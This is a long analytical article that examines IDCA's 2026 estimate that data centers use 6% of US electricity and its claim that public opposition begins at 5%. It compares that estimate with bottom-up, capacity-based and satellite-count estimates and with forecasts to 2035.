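# Data centers' 6% share of US electricity and the claim that public opposition begins at 5%

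## What the analysis said and how its figures fit together

A data center is a building or room of servers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Websites, bank records, streaming video and AI models all depend on data centers, and their demand for electricity has become a political issue in several countries. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, published by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, estimates that data centers now consume 6% of electricity in the United States and 2% worldwide. IDCA also claims that significant opposition begins once data centers use about 5% of a country's electricity, a level the United States has passed by IDCA's own estimate.

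The 6% figure is an estimate of a physical quantity, and other researchers' estimates of it are lower. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, gives a range of 4% to 5%. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reported a figure of roughly 4.5% from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The 5% claim is about how people and governments behave, so testing it takes a different kind of evidence.

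The report dates from May 2026 and accompanies a broader study of the digital economy that IDCA released in January. A news story about the report, *Datacentres using 6% of electricity supply in UK and US, research says* (2026), is dated 13 May. A trade article, Capacity's *Data centres continue to guzzle electricity* (2026), followed a week later. Storrow's *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026), dated 15 July, described an IDCA study released that day. The article gave the same 6% figure for the US, so the study was most likely the May report or an offshoot of it.

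### Who IDCA is and what it discloses

Storrow and IET's *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity* both call IDCA a think tank. That label omits IDCA's close ties to the data center industry. Tech Show London's *Mehdi Paryavi*, a conference biography of IDCA's chairman, calls IDCA an "industry community-run organization" and lists Visa, LinkedIn, Adobe, Vodafone and the US State Department among its members. IDCA (2026) also publishes a standards framework for data centers, which reached version 2.0 in April. It certifies operators too, including Khazna, whose infrastructure and procedures it began auditing in July 2025, according to a press release, Content Engine's *Khazna Data Centers Standardizes on International Data Center Authority (IDCA)*.

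In the TechRadar interview *‘We are the reason that data centers get built and expanded’*, Paryavi called it a paradox to protest against data centers on social media, which itself runs in data centers. He blamed strained grids on policymakers who had neglected old infrastructure, and he said operators should spend part of their revenue on talking to and educating their neighbors. He has no obvious reason to invent public hostility toward his own industry, which counts a little in favor of the 5% claim. But he also argues for "master planning", with computing concentrated in a few purpose-made hubs, and a warning that unplanned growth provokes a backlash supports that argument. His motives are weak evidence either way, so it matters more whether an outsider can check the work.

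IDCA describes its method in two sentences. Its researchers scan public reports from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the World Bank, the United Nations, the International Telecommunication Union and government agencies in the US and the EU. They also receive private feedback from governments, large data center and cloud operators, developers and investors, and add their own research. In its overview chapters, IDCA does not give the sources for each country's number, the minimum size of server room it counts, or the margin of error. Readers can therefore check the figures against each other and against other estimates, but cannot reproduce them.

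### From gigawatts to a share of electricity

IDCA states its main results in gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, as a speed is a rate of travel. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount used over time, like the distance covered. Something that draws one gigawatt without pause for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. IDCA puts US data centers at 29.2 GW, so the sum runs:

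29.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 256 TWh a year

256 TWh ÷ 0.06 ≈ 4,260 TWh a year for the whole country

The second line is a realistic total for the United States, so the gigawatt figure and the percentage are consistent. IDCA rounds the share to a whole number, so the unrounded share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the implied total anywhere from about 3,900 to 4,650 TWh.

The same calculation works for the other places in the report's overview. The last column below comes from a ranking of national shares in Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, which took it from the same IDCA report.

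| Place | Power (GW) | Energy per year (TWh) | Share in IDCA's overview | Implied total electricity (TWh) | Share in the league table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 67.7 | 593 | 2% | 29,700 | – |
| United States | 29.2 | 256 | 6% | 4,260 | 6% |
| China | 8.5 | 74 | 0.8% | 9,300 | 0.8% |
| Germany | 5.5 | 48 | 9.5% | 507 | 6.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2.0 | 18 | 5.8% | 302 | 3.6% |
| Japan | 1.7 | 15 | 1.5% | 993 | 1.2% |

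The overview's figures are consistent with each other through the fifth column. The five countries add up to 46.9 GW, or 69% of the world total, and the United States makes up 43%. IDCA's figure of 31.2 GW for the Americas looks low, because it leaves 2.0 GW for Canada and all of Latin America combined, no more than for the United Kingdom.

The differences in the last column are far too wide to be rounding. Germany is at 9.5% in one list and 6.1% in the other, and the UK is at 5.8% and 3.6%. If Germany uses about 507 TWh in all, a 6.1% share means 3.5 GW of data centers, not 5.5 GW. IDCA's overview places Switzerland above 9% and describes Lithuania as still approaching that level, but in the league table Lithuania is at 11.1% and Switzerland is not in the top ten. Perhaps IDCA compiled the two lists at different times or with different rules for small sites. Its percentages for European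 countries are less certain than the decimal places suggest. The British government's own estimate for the UK in 2025, as Capacity notes, was 2.5%. The US figure is 6% in both lists.

The world total can be checked against estimates from the research firm Gartner (2026), which puts data centers at 447 TWh in 2025 and expects 565 TWh in 2026. IDCA's 67.7 GW, running all year, comes to 593 TWh, which is a third above Gartner's figure for 2025 and 5% above the one for 2026. IDCA describes consumption "now", in the spring of 2026, so a fair comparison falls somewhere between the two. IDCA's figure is therefore high, but not extremely so. The forecasts for 2030 differ much more. In the Khazna press release, Paryavi projected as much as 250 to 300 GW by 2030, while Gartner expects a little over 1,200 TWh in that year, equal to about 137 GW of steady use.

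Multiplying gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the right consumption only if the gigawatts are average use. Installed capacity is the most power a site can draw, and sites seldom draw it all. Storrow gives IDCA's US figure as 256 TWh, which is what 29.2 GW comes to if drawn every hour of the year, so IDCA evidently treats the 29.2 GW as average use. It also writes in its report that US data centers "consume" that amount. But Computer Weekly calls the same gigawatts capacity, and so did Paryavi in the Khazna release when he gave an earlier world total of around 55 GW. If 29.2 GW were capacity and the sites drew three-quarters of it on average, consumption would be 192 TWh and the US share would be 4.5%, the same as Berkeley Lab's. Nothing in the report proves that IDCA confused capacity with average use, but such an error would be enough to explain the whole gap between its figure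 and Berkeley Lab's.

### What goes into the 6%

IDCA says its figures are higher than others because it counts the room-sized data centers that small and medium-sized companies keep on their premises. These are numerous and less efficient than large purpose-built facilities. IDCA gives the same reason for Germany, where many mid-sized family firms still run their own servers.

This explanation is reasonable, since a study that covers only large commercial sites will miss servers in back rooms. The difference between 4.5% and 6% of US electricity is about 64 TWh a year, or 7.3 GW. For small server rooms to account for all of that, they would have to use a quarter of the data center electricity IDCA counts in the United States, and Berkeley Lab would have to have left out every one of them. They probably explain some of the difference but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

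Small server rooms, such as one in an accountant's office, don't draw public opposition. If they account for a good part of the 6%, then the large new campuses that neighbors can see and object to account for less than 6%, and any link between the national share and public anger is weaker.

For China, by contrast, IDCA finds a smaller footprint than some other estimates do. It says that neither the Chinese government nor the major vendors and utilities publish usable statistics, and that much of the country's capacity is unused. It has raised its Chinese figure by "a couple of gigawatts" since 2025.

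IDCA's overview also includes a widely repeated estimate that as much as 13% of US data center consumption comes from "zombie" cloud services. These are programs that customers started on rented servers and then forgot, but that still occupy the machines. Thirteen percent of 29.2 GW is 3.8 GW, consistent with IDCA's phrase "in excess of 3GW", which it compares to the output of three nuclear reactors. The 6% share already includes this electricity. If all of these services and their servers were shut down, the US share would drop to about 5.2%. IDCA gives no method for the estimate in its overview. Capacity reported that IDCA found this level of waste worldwide, but IDCA only presumes that similar inefficiency exists elsewhere.

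### Three growth rates

Press stories about the report give growth of 15%, 17% and 36%, sometimes within a few paragraphs of each other. They measure different things.

The 36% is the two-year rise in data centers' power worldwide, to 67.7 GW, which implies a starting point of 49.8 GW. The 17% in Storrow's headline is the growth in their consumption during 2025 alone. It agrees with the 36%, since two years of 17% growth compound to 37%. Capacity quotes the IEA for the same 17% in 2025, but IDCA lists the IEA among its sources, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The 15% is the rise in data centers' *share* of the world's electricity, which grows more slowly than their consumption because everyone else's consumption grows too. IDCA gives that share as 1.7% in 2024, 1.9% in the middle of 2025 and 2% now. Those rounded figures give a rise of 18% from 2024 to now, and the unrounded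 ones could give 15%.

If data centers' power rose 36% in two years while world electricity demand grew 3% a year, their share of world electricity would have risen from 1.7% to about 2.2%, rather than 2%. The 3% is an IEA figure that Capacity cites, and it makes 6% over two years. The new share equals the old share times the growth of data centers, divided by the growth of all electricity use, or 1.7% × 1.36 ÷ 1.06. For the share to be 2.0%, the world's total electricity use would have had to grow by nearly 16% in two years.

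The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons start from different dates. At the growth rates just given, the share would take about sixteen months to rise from 1.7% to 2%, which would put the 1.7% near the end of 2024 or the start of 2025. The 36% comparison starts earlier, in the spring of 2024, when the share would have been closer to 1.6% at the same rates. The earlier total of around 55 GW fits this explanation because it works out to 1.7% of world electricity, not the 1.9% that IDCA gives for mid-2025. The 15% rise in the share that the May news story places over "the past two years" therefore probably took less time.

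Some of the 36% growth may also come from IDCA's upward revision for China, which adds about 2 GW to the current total. If IDCA did not revise the older total to match, actual growth was closer to 32%.

### The 5% claim

Computer Weekly gives the fullest account of the claim. It reports that "there seemed to be a threshold at which public opposition rises significantly" when data centers use 5% or more of a country's grid, and that governments shift from offering incentives to imposing regulation at the same level. Roger Strukhoff, IDCA's chief research officer, made a similar point to Storrow about a different figure, calling the 6% that the US has now reached a risky threshold for developers.

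"Seemed" is the right word, because IDCA's support for the claim, given in its chapter on regional usage, is a list of countries. Data centers in Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland use more than 9% of national electricity and are "provoking political and societal angst" there. Ireland, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia and the UK are approaching that level, and IDCA reports the same unease in them. In the US, where the share is 6%, communities in several regions have pushed back, and developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, California and many parts of the Midwest face delays of several years in getting power.

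The list makes it plausible that heavy electricity use by data centers and political trouble go together, but it is much weaker evidence that the trouble starts at 5%. The cases in the overview run from 5.8% upward, which would fit a threshold of 3% just as well. Finding where opposition begins would require countries on both sides of the line, a measure of significant opposition, and the date it first appeared in each country. Few countries are near the line. More than 70 use under 0.1% of their electricity for data centers, according to Computer Weekly's summary, so they provide no evidence about what happens at 4% or 6%. Australia, at 5.1% in the league table, Hong Kong, at 6%, and Luxembourg, at 6.3%, would be the natural test cases. None of them is on IDCA's list of troubled countries.

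The conflicting percentages weaken the claim that public opposition begins at 5%. IDCA names the UK as a country where data centers are causing unease, which supports the claim if their share of UK electricity is 5.8% but contradicts it if the share is 3.6%, the figure in the league table. The US has the same problem on a larger scale. If Berkeley Lab's 4.5% is closer to the truth than IDCA's 6%, the American pushback that IDCA describes started before the country reached 5%.

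Years-long waits for a grid connection result from a shortage of wires and power plants, and would happen even if every neighbor supported the project. Delays and protests may well share a cause, but a delay is not evidence of a protest. The national share is also an average, which may describe what residents live with in Singapore, a single city. In the US, where IDCA itself locates the pushback in particular regions, the average is a poor guide to how many data centers are near any given town.

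### The 6.25% model

The report also uses a figure of 6.25%, which is easy to confuse with the 5% claim. To judge how much room each country has for more data centers, IDCA built what it calls an optimized model. The model describes a country with ideal social and economic conditions and a strong grid that is 95% renewable, and IDCA assumes that data centers there consume 6.25% of the electricity.

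The headroom ranking seems to be little more than 6.25% of each country's total electricity, less what its data centers already use. China's total of 9,300 TWh a year is an average of 1,062 GW. Taking 6.25% of that and subtracting the 8.5 GW that data centers already use leaves about 58 GW. Computer Weekly gives IDCA's figure for China's headroom as 58.9 GW. The same calculation gives 5.4 GW for Japan, where the published figure is 5.5 GW.

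In Computer Weekly's account, though, the number is also an "effective cap" for developed nations, the point where data center consumption correlates very strongly with political action and community pushback that cancel or slow projects. The account includes no correlation coefficient or list of canceled projects, and the model can't supply them because its calculation doesn't include public opinion. For the US, the model allows 30.4 GW, which is 1.2 GW more than IDCA says data centers already draw. At the worldwide growth rate of 17% a year, they would use up that margin in about three months. Germany, at 9.5%, passed the supposed cap long ago.

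## Model estimates and forecasts of the US share

Nobody outside IDCA can recalculate its 6% figure, but several other organizations have estimated the same share and explained their methods. The most fully documented model comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a California research center funded by the US Department of Energy. Its best-known estimate is that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity consumption. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still gave that figure in January.

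*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated Berkeley Lab's model in June. It estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and calculates growth of 22% in 2025 and another 29% in 2026, which works out to about 234 TWh and 302 TWh. The US used 4,195 TWh in total in 2025 and is forecast to use 4,248 TWh in 2026, according to government figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The model therefore implies a data center share of 5.6% in 2025 and 7.1% in 2026.

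This makes IDCA's 6% more plausible. It is higher than Berkeley Lab's figure of roughly 4.5%, but that figure is about right for 2023 or 2024, and IDCA was describing the spring of 2026. How strongly the model's agreement supports the 6% depends on how the model works and how good its inputs are.

### How a bottom-up model works

A bottom-up model adds up equipment instead of reading meters. Berkeley Lab gets sales data from two market research firms, IDC and Omdia, which track how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year. From these it works out how many machines are running:

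servers installed = last year's installed servers + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server is retired five years after it ships and a conventional one after 5.7 years. On that assumption, the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, including 4.2 million with accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI work.

The next step is the power each server draws. Manufacturers publish a rated power, the most a machine can draw, but servers spend much of their time waiting for work. The model takes a weighted average:

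average power = (power when busy × utilization) + (power when idle × (1 − utilization))

Utilization is the computing a server does over a year as a fraction of the most it could do. It differs greatly between the two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training creates a model and keeps servers busy for weeks, and Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for it. Inference runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Operators install enough servers for the busiest hour of the day, so many sit idle at night, and Smith and colleagues assume that utilization reaches only 20% by 2030.

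The model calculates the servers' annual energy use by multiplying their number by their average power and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. It does the same for separate storage and networking equipment. It then multiplies the total by the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, to account for cooling and electrical losses. A PUE of 1.45, the US average for 2024, means a facility uses 1.45 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment. Newer AI sites, many of which use liquid cooling, average about 1.14.

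### A worked example

An imaginary company starts the year with 400,000 AI servers. It installs 150,000 more and retires the 50,000 it bought five years ago, leaving 500,000. Each server has a rated power of 10 kilowatts, draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, and has a utilization of 20%. The idle fraction, lifetime, utilization and PUE come from Berkeley Lab, while the fleet, its rated power and its busy power are invented.

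(8 kW × 0.2) + (2 kW × 0.8) = 3.2 kW per server

500,000 × 3.2 kW = 1.6 GW

1.6 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 14 TWh

14 TWh × 1.14 ≈ 16 TWh a year

The servers are rated for a total of 5 GW but draw less than a third of that on average. If the company used the same servers for training, at 80% utilization, each would draw an average of 6.8 kW and together they would use 34 TWh a year.

If the inference servers were slightly busier and drew slightly more power when idle, with utilization of 30% and idle power of 3 kilowatts, their average power would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 kilowatts. The company's electricity use would rise by 41% without any new servers. When Smith and colleagues made this change in the full model, their figure for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh. That increase, just over 20%, is smaller than 41% because AI inference is only part of the total.

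### How good the inputs are

That test matters because nobody has good measurements of either number. Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition assumed 40% utilization for inference. After several industry experts said this was much too high, Smith and colleagues cut it sharply, but noted a lack of data to confirm the new value. Their idle figure of 20% comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some experts suggested it could be as high as 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep machines ready to respond quickly, but a hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20% figure.

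IDC's sales data use worldwide shipments as the US figure for custom AI chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. Some of these chips run in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so the model overstates US consumption by an amount nobody has published. Custom chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. IDC has also lowered its count of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, which is partly why the new model implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from the widely cited 176 TWh.

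The equations also don't account for delays between delivery and use. A server waiting in a warehouse because its data center has no power still counts toward the installed base. Long waits for grid connections could therefore inflate the figures for 2025 and 2026, which are already partly or wholly projections because the main sales data stop in the third quarter of 2025. The 192 TWh figure for 2024 is the most reliable, and the 302 TWh figure for 2026 is much less certain.

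### Starting from buildings instead of servers

Other analysts identify data centers from permits, company announcements and satellite images, add up their capacity, and multiply the total by an assumed rate of use. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) estimates demand of 31 GW for 2025 and assumes that data centers draw 70% of their capacity, which implies a capacity of about 44 or 45 GW. The energy research firm BloombergNEF counted slightly more capacity, 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive.

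It is hard to overlook a building the size of several football fields, so the capacity totals are fairly close. The rate of use is much less certain. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of the grid capacity they request, because operators build in spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. Gartner gives both energy and power for the world, 447 TWh and 104 GW in 2025, and dividing one by the other yields 49%. BloombergNEF's figures imply about 60%. Applied to the same 47 GW, these rates produce very different shares of US electricity in 2025:

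| Assumed rate of use | Energy per year (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 206 | 4.9% |
| 60% | 247 | 5.9% |
| 70% | 288 | 6.9% |

Some of this disagreement arises because "capacity" can mean either the computing load a building can support or the larger connection its owner requests from the utility. Seventy percent of the smaller number may be the same amount of electricity as 50% of the larger one. But an analyst who takes a capacity from one source and a rate of use from another can easily change the estimated national share by a percentage point or more.

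The capacity counts help clarify whether IDCA's 29.2 GW is average use or mislabeled installed capacity. If the country has around 45 GW of capacity, 29.2 GW is far too low to be a complete count of it, but reasonable for average use.

### Why 4.1% of the peak is about 6% of the energy

Goldman Sachs also puts data centers' share of peak summer demand at 4.1% in 2025, a figure that isn't directly comparable to the other estimates. Peak demand is the highest level that the country's electricity use reaches, usually on a hot afternoon when many air conditioners are running. Grid planners care about it because there must be enough power plants to meet it.

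If 31 GW is 4.1% of the peak, the peak is about 756 GW. Average demand in 2025 was 479 GW, based on 4,195 TWh used over 8,760 hours. Data centers run day and night all year, so their demand changes little while other demand rises and falls. A steady 31 GW is therefore 4.1% of demand at the peak and 6.5% of the electricity used in a year.

Even 6.5% is a little too high for 2025 as a whole. The 31 GW seems to be demand at the end of the year, since Goldman Sachs' 2027 demand figure is likewise 70% of its capacity figure for the end of 2027. Capacity grew by 8.5 GW during 2025. Averaging demand at the start and end of the year gives about 28.6 GW, or 250 TWh, which is 6.0% of US electricity.

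### The current estimates compared

The IEA's recent publications contain no US total for data centers, but one can be calculated. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that US electricity demand will rise by more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with data centers responsible for about half, or roughly 210 TWh. Smith and colleagues give the IEA's projection for US data centers in 2030 as approximately 430 TWh, which leaves about 220 TWh for 2025. Gartner's June release covers only the world, so its row below uses IDCA's finding that the United States makes up 43% of the total.

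The BloombergNEF share is from *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A tilde marks a number calculated from published figures.

| Source | Period | Method | What it covers | US energy (TWh) | Share | Total it is a share of (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | Bottom-up | Servers sold in the US, no crypto mining | 192 | 4.7% | ~4,085 |
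| Smith and colleagues | 2025, part forecast | Bottom-up | Same | ~234 | ~5.6% | 4,195 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026, forecast | Bottom-up | Same | ~302 | ~7.1% | 4,248 |
| IEA | 2025 | Mostly bottom-up | All data centers | ~220 | ~5.2% | 4,195 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Capacity × 70% | Tracked facilities | ~250 | ~6.0% | 4,195 |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | Capacity | Tracked facilities | ~250 | 5.9% | ~4,248 |
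| IDCA | Spring 2026 | Public reports and private feedback | Includes companies' own server rooms | 256 | 6% | ~4,260 |
| Gartner | 2026, forecast | Equipment types | World total, US part assumed | ~243 | ~5.7% | 4,248 |
| EPRI | Early 2026 | State capacity data | US data centers | – | 4–5% | – |

Most of the estimates for 2025 and 2026 lie between 5% and 6%, though EPRI's is lower and Berkeley Lab's forecast for 2026 is higher. The nine estimates are not independent of one another. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, and the facility trackers rely on many of the same announcements. The IEA and Berkeley Lab figures for growth are encouragingly close. According to the IEA, data centers made up half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025. Total demand rose by 2.1%, or about 86 TWh, so data centers added about 43 TWh. Berkeley Lab's 22% growth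 comes to 42 TWh.

IDCA's figure of 256 TWh is 64 TWh above Berkeley Lab's for 2024, mostly because the two figures cover different periods. Berkeley Lab's growth rates imply about 260 TWh for the twelve months to May 2026, when IDCA published its figure, which closes the gap. If IDCA meant the annualized rate of use in May itself, the comparable Berkeley Lab figure would be nearer 290 TWh, and IDCA's would be lower.

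Small sites can therefore explain little of the difference, although IDCA says they are why its figures are higher than others. Berkeley Lab starts from total server shipments, so its count should already include a server in a dentist's back room. Facility trackers such as BloombergNEF are much more likely to miss that server, yet BloombergNEF's estimate is still 5.9%. Counting only individually identified sites gives a much lower total. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) puts the electricity use of the 403 data centers in a Harvard-led study at 82 TWh.

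Cryptocurrency mining could matter more. Miners run warehouses full of computers, but Berkeley Lab leaves them out. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) includes them alongside hyperscale and leased data centers. Its total for 2025 is 64.4 GW, about 17 GW above BloombergNEF's, though part of that gap comes from other differences in counting. The US Energy Information Administration estimated in early 2024 that miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. Including them could raise an estimate by about 25 to nearly 100 TWh.

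Data centers' share currently hardly changes whether it is calculated from US electricity use in 2025 or the forecast for 2026. IDCA's figure of 256 TWh is 6.1% of the 2025 total and 6.0% of the 2026 forecast.

The date when the US share passed 5% is as useful for assessing the 5% claim as the current share. Berkeley Lab's model puts the share at 4.7% in 2024 and 5.6% in 2025, and the IEA's numbers also put 2025 above 5%. If these estimates are right, 2025 was the first full year above 5%, and any widespread opposition in 2023 or 2024 came before the supposed threshold. Under EPRI's range, the share may still be below 5%.

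### The 7% figure

A higher figure, 7%, appears in The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, which credits it to the IEA's annual review of world energy. The electricity chapter of the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that data centers' consumption grew 17% worldwide and that they accounted for half of US demand growth, but it gives no figure for their share of US consumption.

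The 7% figure is also inconsistent with the IEA's other work. Seven percent of US electricity in 2025 would be 294 TWh, or 61% of the 485 TWh that *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives for data centers worldwide that year. The IEA's projections imply a US share of about 45%.

Goldman Sachs' May article puts data centers' share of peak summer demand at 4.1% for 2025, 5.3% for 2026 and 8.5% for 2027, and does not give a 7% estimate. One way to get 7% is to apply Goldman Sachs' 70% rate of use to BloombergNEF's 47 GW. Berkeley Lab's forecast for 2026 also rounds to 7%. The figure may therefore be about right for 2026, but a writer who uses it should credit Berkeley Lab's model and call it a forecast.

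### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

In April 2025 BloombergNEF expected US data centers to reach about 78 GW in 2035. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) covered its December forecast of 106 GW. By July 2026 the forecast was 194 GW, two and a half times the April 2025 figure. BloombergNEF now expects data centers to use around 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035. The 2035 share would be 34% in PJM, the grid region that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, and 22% on the main Texas grid.

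The 194 GW is installed capacity, though press reports often call it "demand". If data centers drew that much all year, they would use 1,700 TWh, which would be 20% of the total only if the country's electricity use had doubled. At a 60% rate of use, they would need about 1,020 TWh, which is 20% of a more believable total of 5,100 TWh.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes the July increase in its forecast mainly to the list of announced US projects, which had grown by 101 GW since December. The forecast for 2035 rose by 88 GW over the same period. Projects have also become much larger. A BloombergNEF analyst told Utility Dive that a one-gigawatt project was big a year ago, and that the firm now tracks more than 70 of at least that size.

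Announcing a data center costs little compared with building one. Companies that have never built one are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. BloombergNEF also compared each of the 100 largest projects with the largest one its developer had already completed. The typical project was 2.1 times as large in early 2015 and 8.7 times as large at the end of 2025. The firm says this might not cause cancellations but does make delays and failures more likely.

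Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh annually. But people's use of AI is shifting toward tasks such as generating video or having an agent work through a long task, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Any forecast for the 2030s is partly a guess about whether efficiency gains will outpace the growth in investment and in energy-intensive uses.

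Other forecasters have also raised their numbers. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) examined a scenario in which data center demand grows 30% faster through 2030 than they had assumed a year before. The exception is the IEA, whose central projection has barely changed since 2025. It expects world data center consumption to reach 950 TWh in 2030, compared with more than 1,200 TWh in Gartner's forecast.

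| Forecast for 2030 | US data centers | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | about 430 TWh | ~9% |
| EPRI | 390–800 TWh | 9–17% |
| Smith and colleagues, central case | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521–843 TWh | 9.5–15.3% |
| BloombergNEF | 118 GW of capacity | about 12% |

Estimates of data centers' share in 2030 depend heavily on the forecast for total US electricity use. Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast of roughly 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the body that oversees grid reliability. In that forecast, electricity use outside data centers grows by 24% in six years, which would be remarkable after a long period of slow growth. Adding the IEA's 420 TWh to US consumption in 2025 gives about 4,600 TWh. With that total, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for data centers would be 14% of US electricity instead of 11.8%.

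All of these forecasts put the US share well above 6.25%, which IDCA treats as an effective cap for developed countries. In Berkeley Lab's model, the share passes that level in 2026.

### Limits on construction

BloombergNEF ran a second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips, to estimate how much data center capacity could be built if power were not a constraint. US capacity in that scenario is 42 GW higher than in the main forecast in 2030 and 63 GW higher in 2033. Either data centers will be built faster than BloombergNEF expects, or some of those chips will go abroad, replace older ones or go unsold.

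Grid connections are the tightest limit. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Growth from 47 GW to 194 GW by 2035 would add 147 GW in ten years. At 10 GW a year, the grid would connect 100 GW of that, and BloombergNEF calculates that on-site gas plants would have to supply the rest, which it puts at 48 GW. Tom's Hardware gives the record year as 7.1 GW, but BloombergNEF's calculation uses 10 GW.

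Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants, although only 56% of that capacity has a target date. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using satellite tracking, it found that land clearing or construction had begun at about a fifth of the US projects. On-site plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand because there is no grid to supply power when a turbine stops.

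Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, lead times for large transformers have risen to as much as five years, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. In the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) said these bottlenecks were why the agency's outlook to 2030 had changed so little despite a boom in investment.

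Some of the planned demand is counted more than once. Developers often apply for power in several regions and then build at the best site, so one data center can appear in the plans of three utilities. Utility Dive reported that other analysts expect a good part of the proposed capacity never to be built, because of these duplicate applications and chip shortages.

### How past forecasts turned out

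The best-known failed forecast came from Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who argued in *Forbes* in 1999 that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that computers and the internet could need half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. The forecast started from that estimate, which is one reason to establish the current share before debating forecasts for 2035.

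Berkeley Lab later erred in the other direction, with a forecast that was too low. Its 2016 study projected that data centers' electricity use would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison. Several estimates that Smith and colleagues collected show use rising from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh in 2023, and Berkeley Lab concluded in 2024 that it had tripled in a decade. Efficiency gains had held consumption steady for years, and the 2016 forecast in effect assumed that they would continue to do so, but data centers then began using AI servers in large numbers.

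More recent forecasts have been more accurate, at least over a year or two. World data center consumption grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. The revised estimate for that year falls at the low end of the range in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. But installed capacity in 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast. In Texas, BloombergNEF had expected 7.4 GW and later counted 8.9 GW.

Construction schedules have been too optimistic. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of data centers due to open within four quarters opened on time, and that the share is lower for projects due later. In its own forecast, it assumes 60% for the coming year and 50% over two years. BloombergNEF's 194 GW figure depends on projects up to nine years away, many of which are not yet under construction.

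## Evidence from facilities, permits and electricity sales

Models of data center electricity use depend on assumptions about how many servers are running and how busy they are. Outsiders can also check the 6% estimate using things they can observe: the buildings, their owners' permits, and utilities' electricity sales.

### The Harvard-led count of 403 sites

The most detailed count of individual sites appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026. A Harvard-led team, with Gianluca Guidi as lead author, used satellite imagery to identify 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that mostly serve cloud and AI companies. *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) gives the team's central estimate of these sites' electricity use as about 82 TWh from May 2024 through April 2025, or 1.8% of the US total.

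The team gathered locations and building footprints for as many sites as it could and included only those it could verify. Images from above show the buildings but not how busy the servers inside are, so the researchers multiplied each site's power capacity by an assumed rate of use, as Goldman Sachs did for the whole country, and ran several operating scenarios. The accuracy of the 82 TWh estimate depends on that assumed rate.

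The percentage also depends on which national total is used. If 82 TWh is 1.8% of US electricity, the total is about 4,560 TWh. The consumption figures behind the other estimates imply a total of about 4,120 TWh for those twelve months, which would put the 403 sites' share at 2.0%. Fortune also gives the share as about 2%. The difference is small, but comparing 1.8% with 6% means comparing shares of two different totals.

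For emissions, the researchers used Environmental Protection Agency data on the power plants in each site's regional grid. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, and the sites accounted for 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, or 0.31 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Downing (2026), in *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, put this at two to three times an estimate for 2018. (The unit in that headline should be terawatt-hours.)

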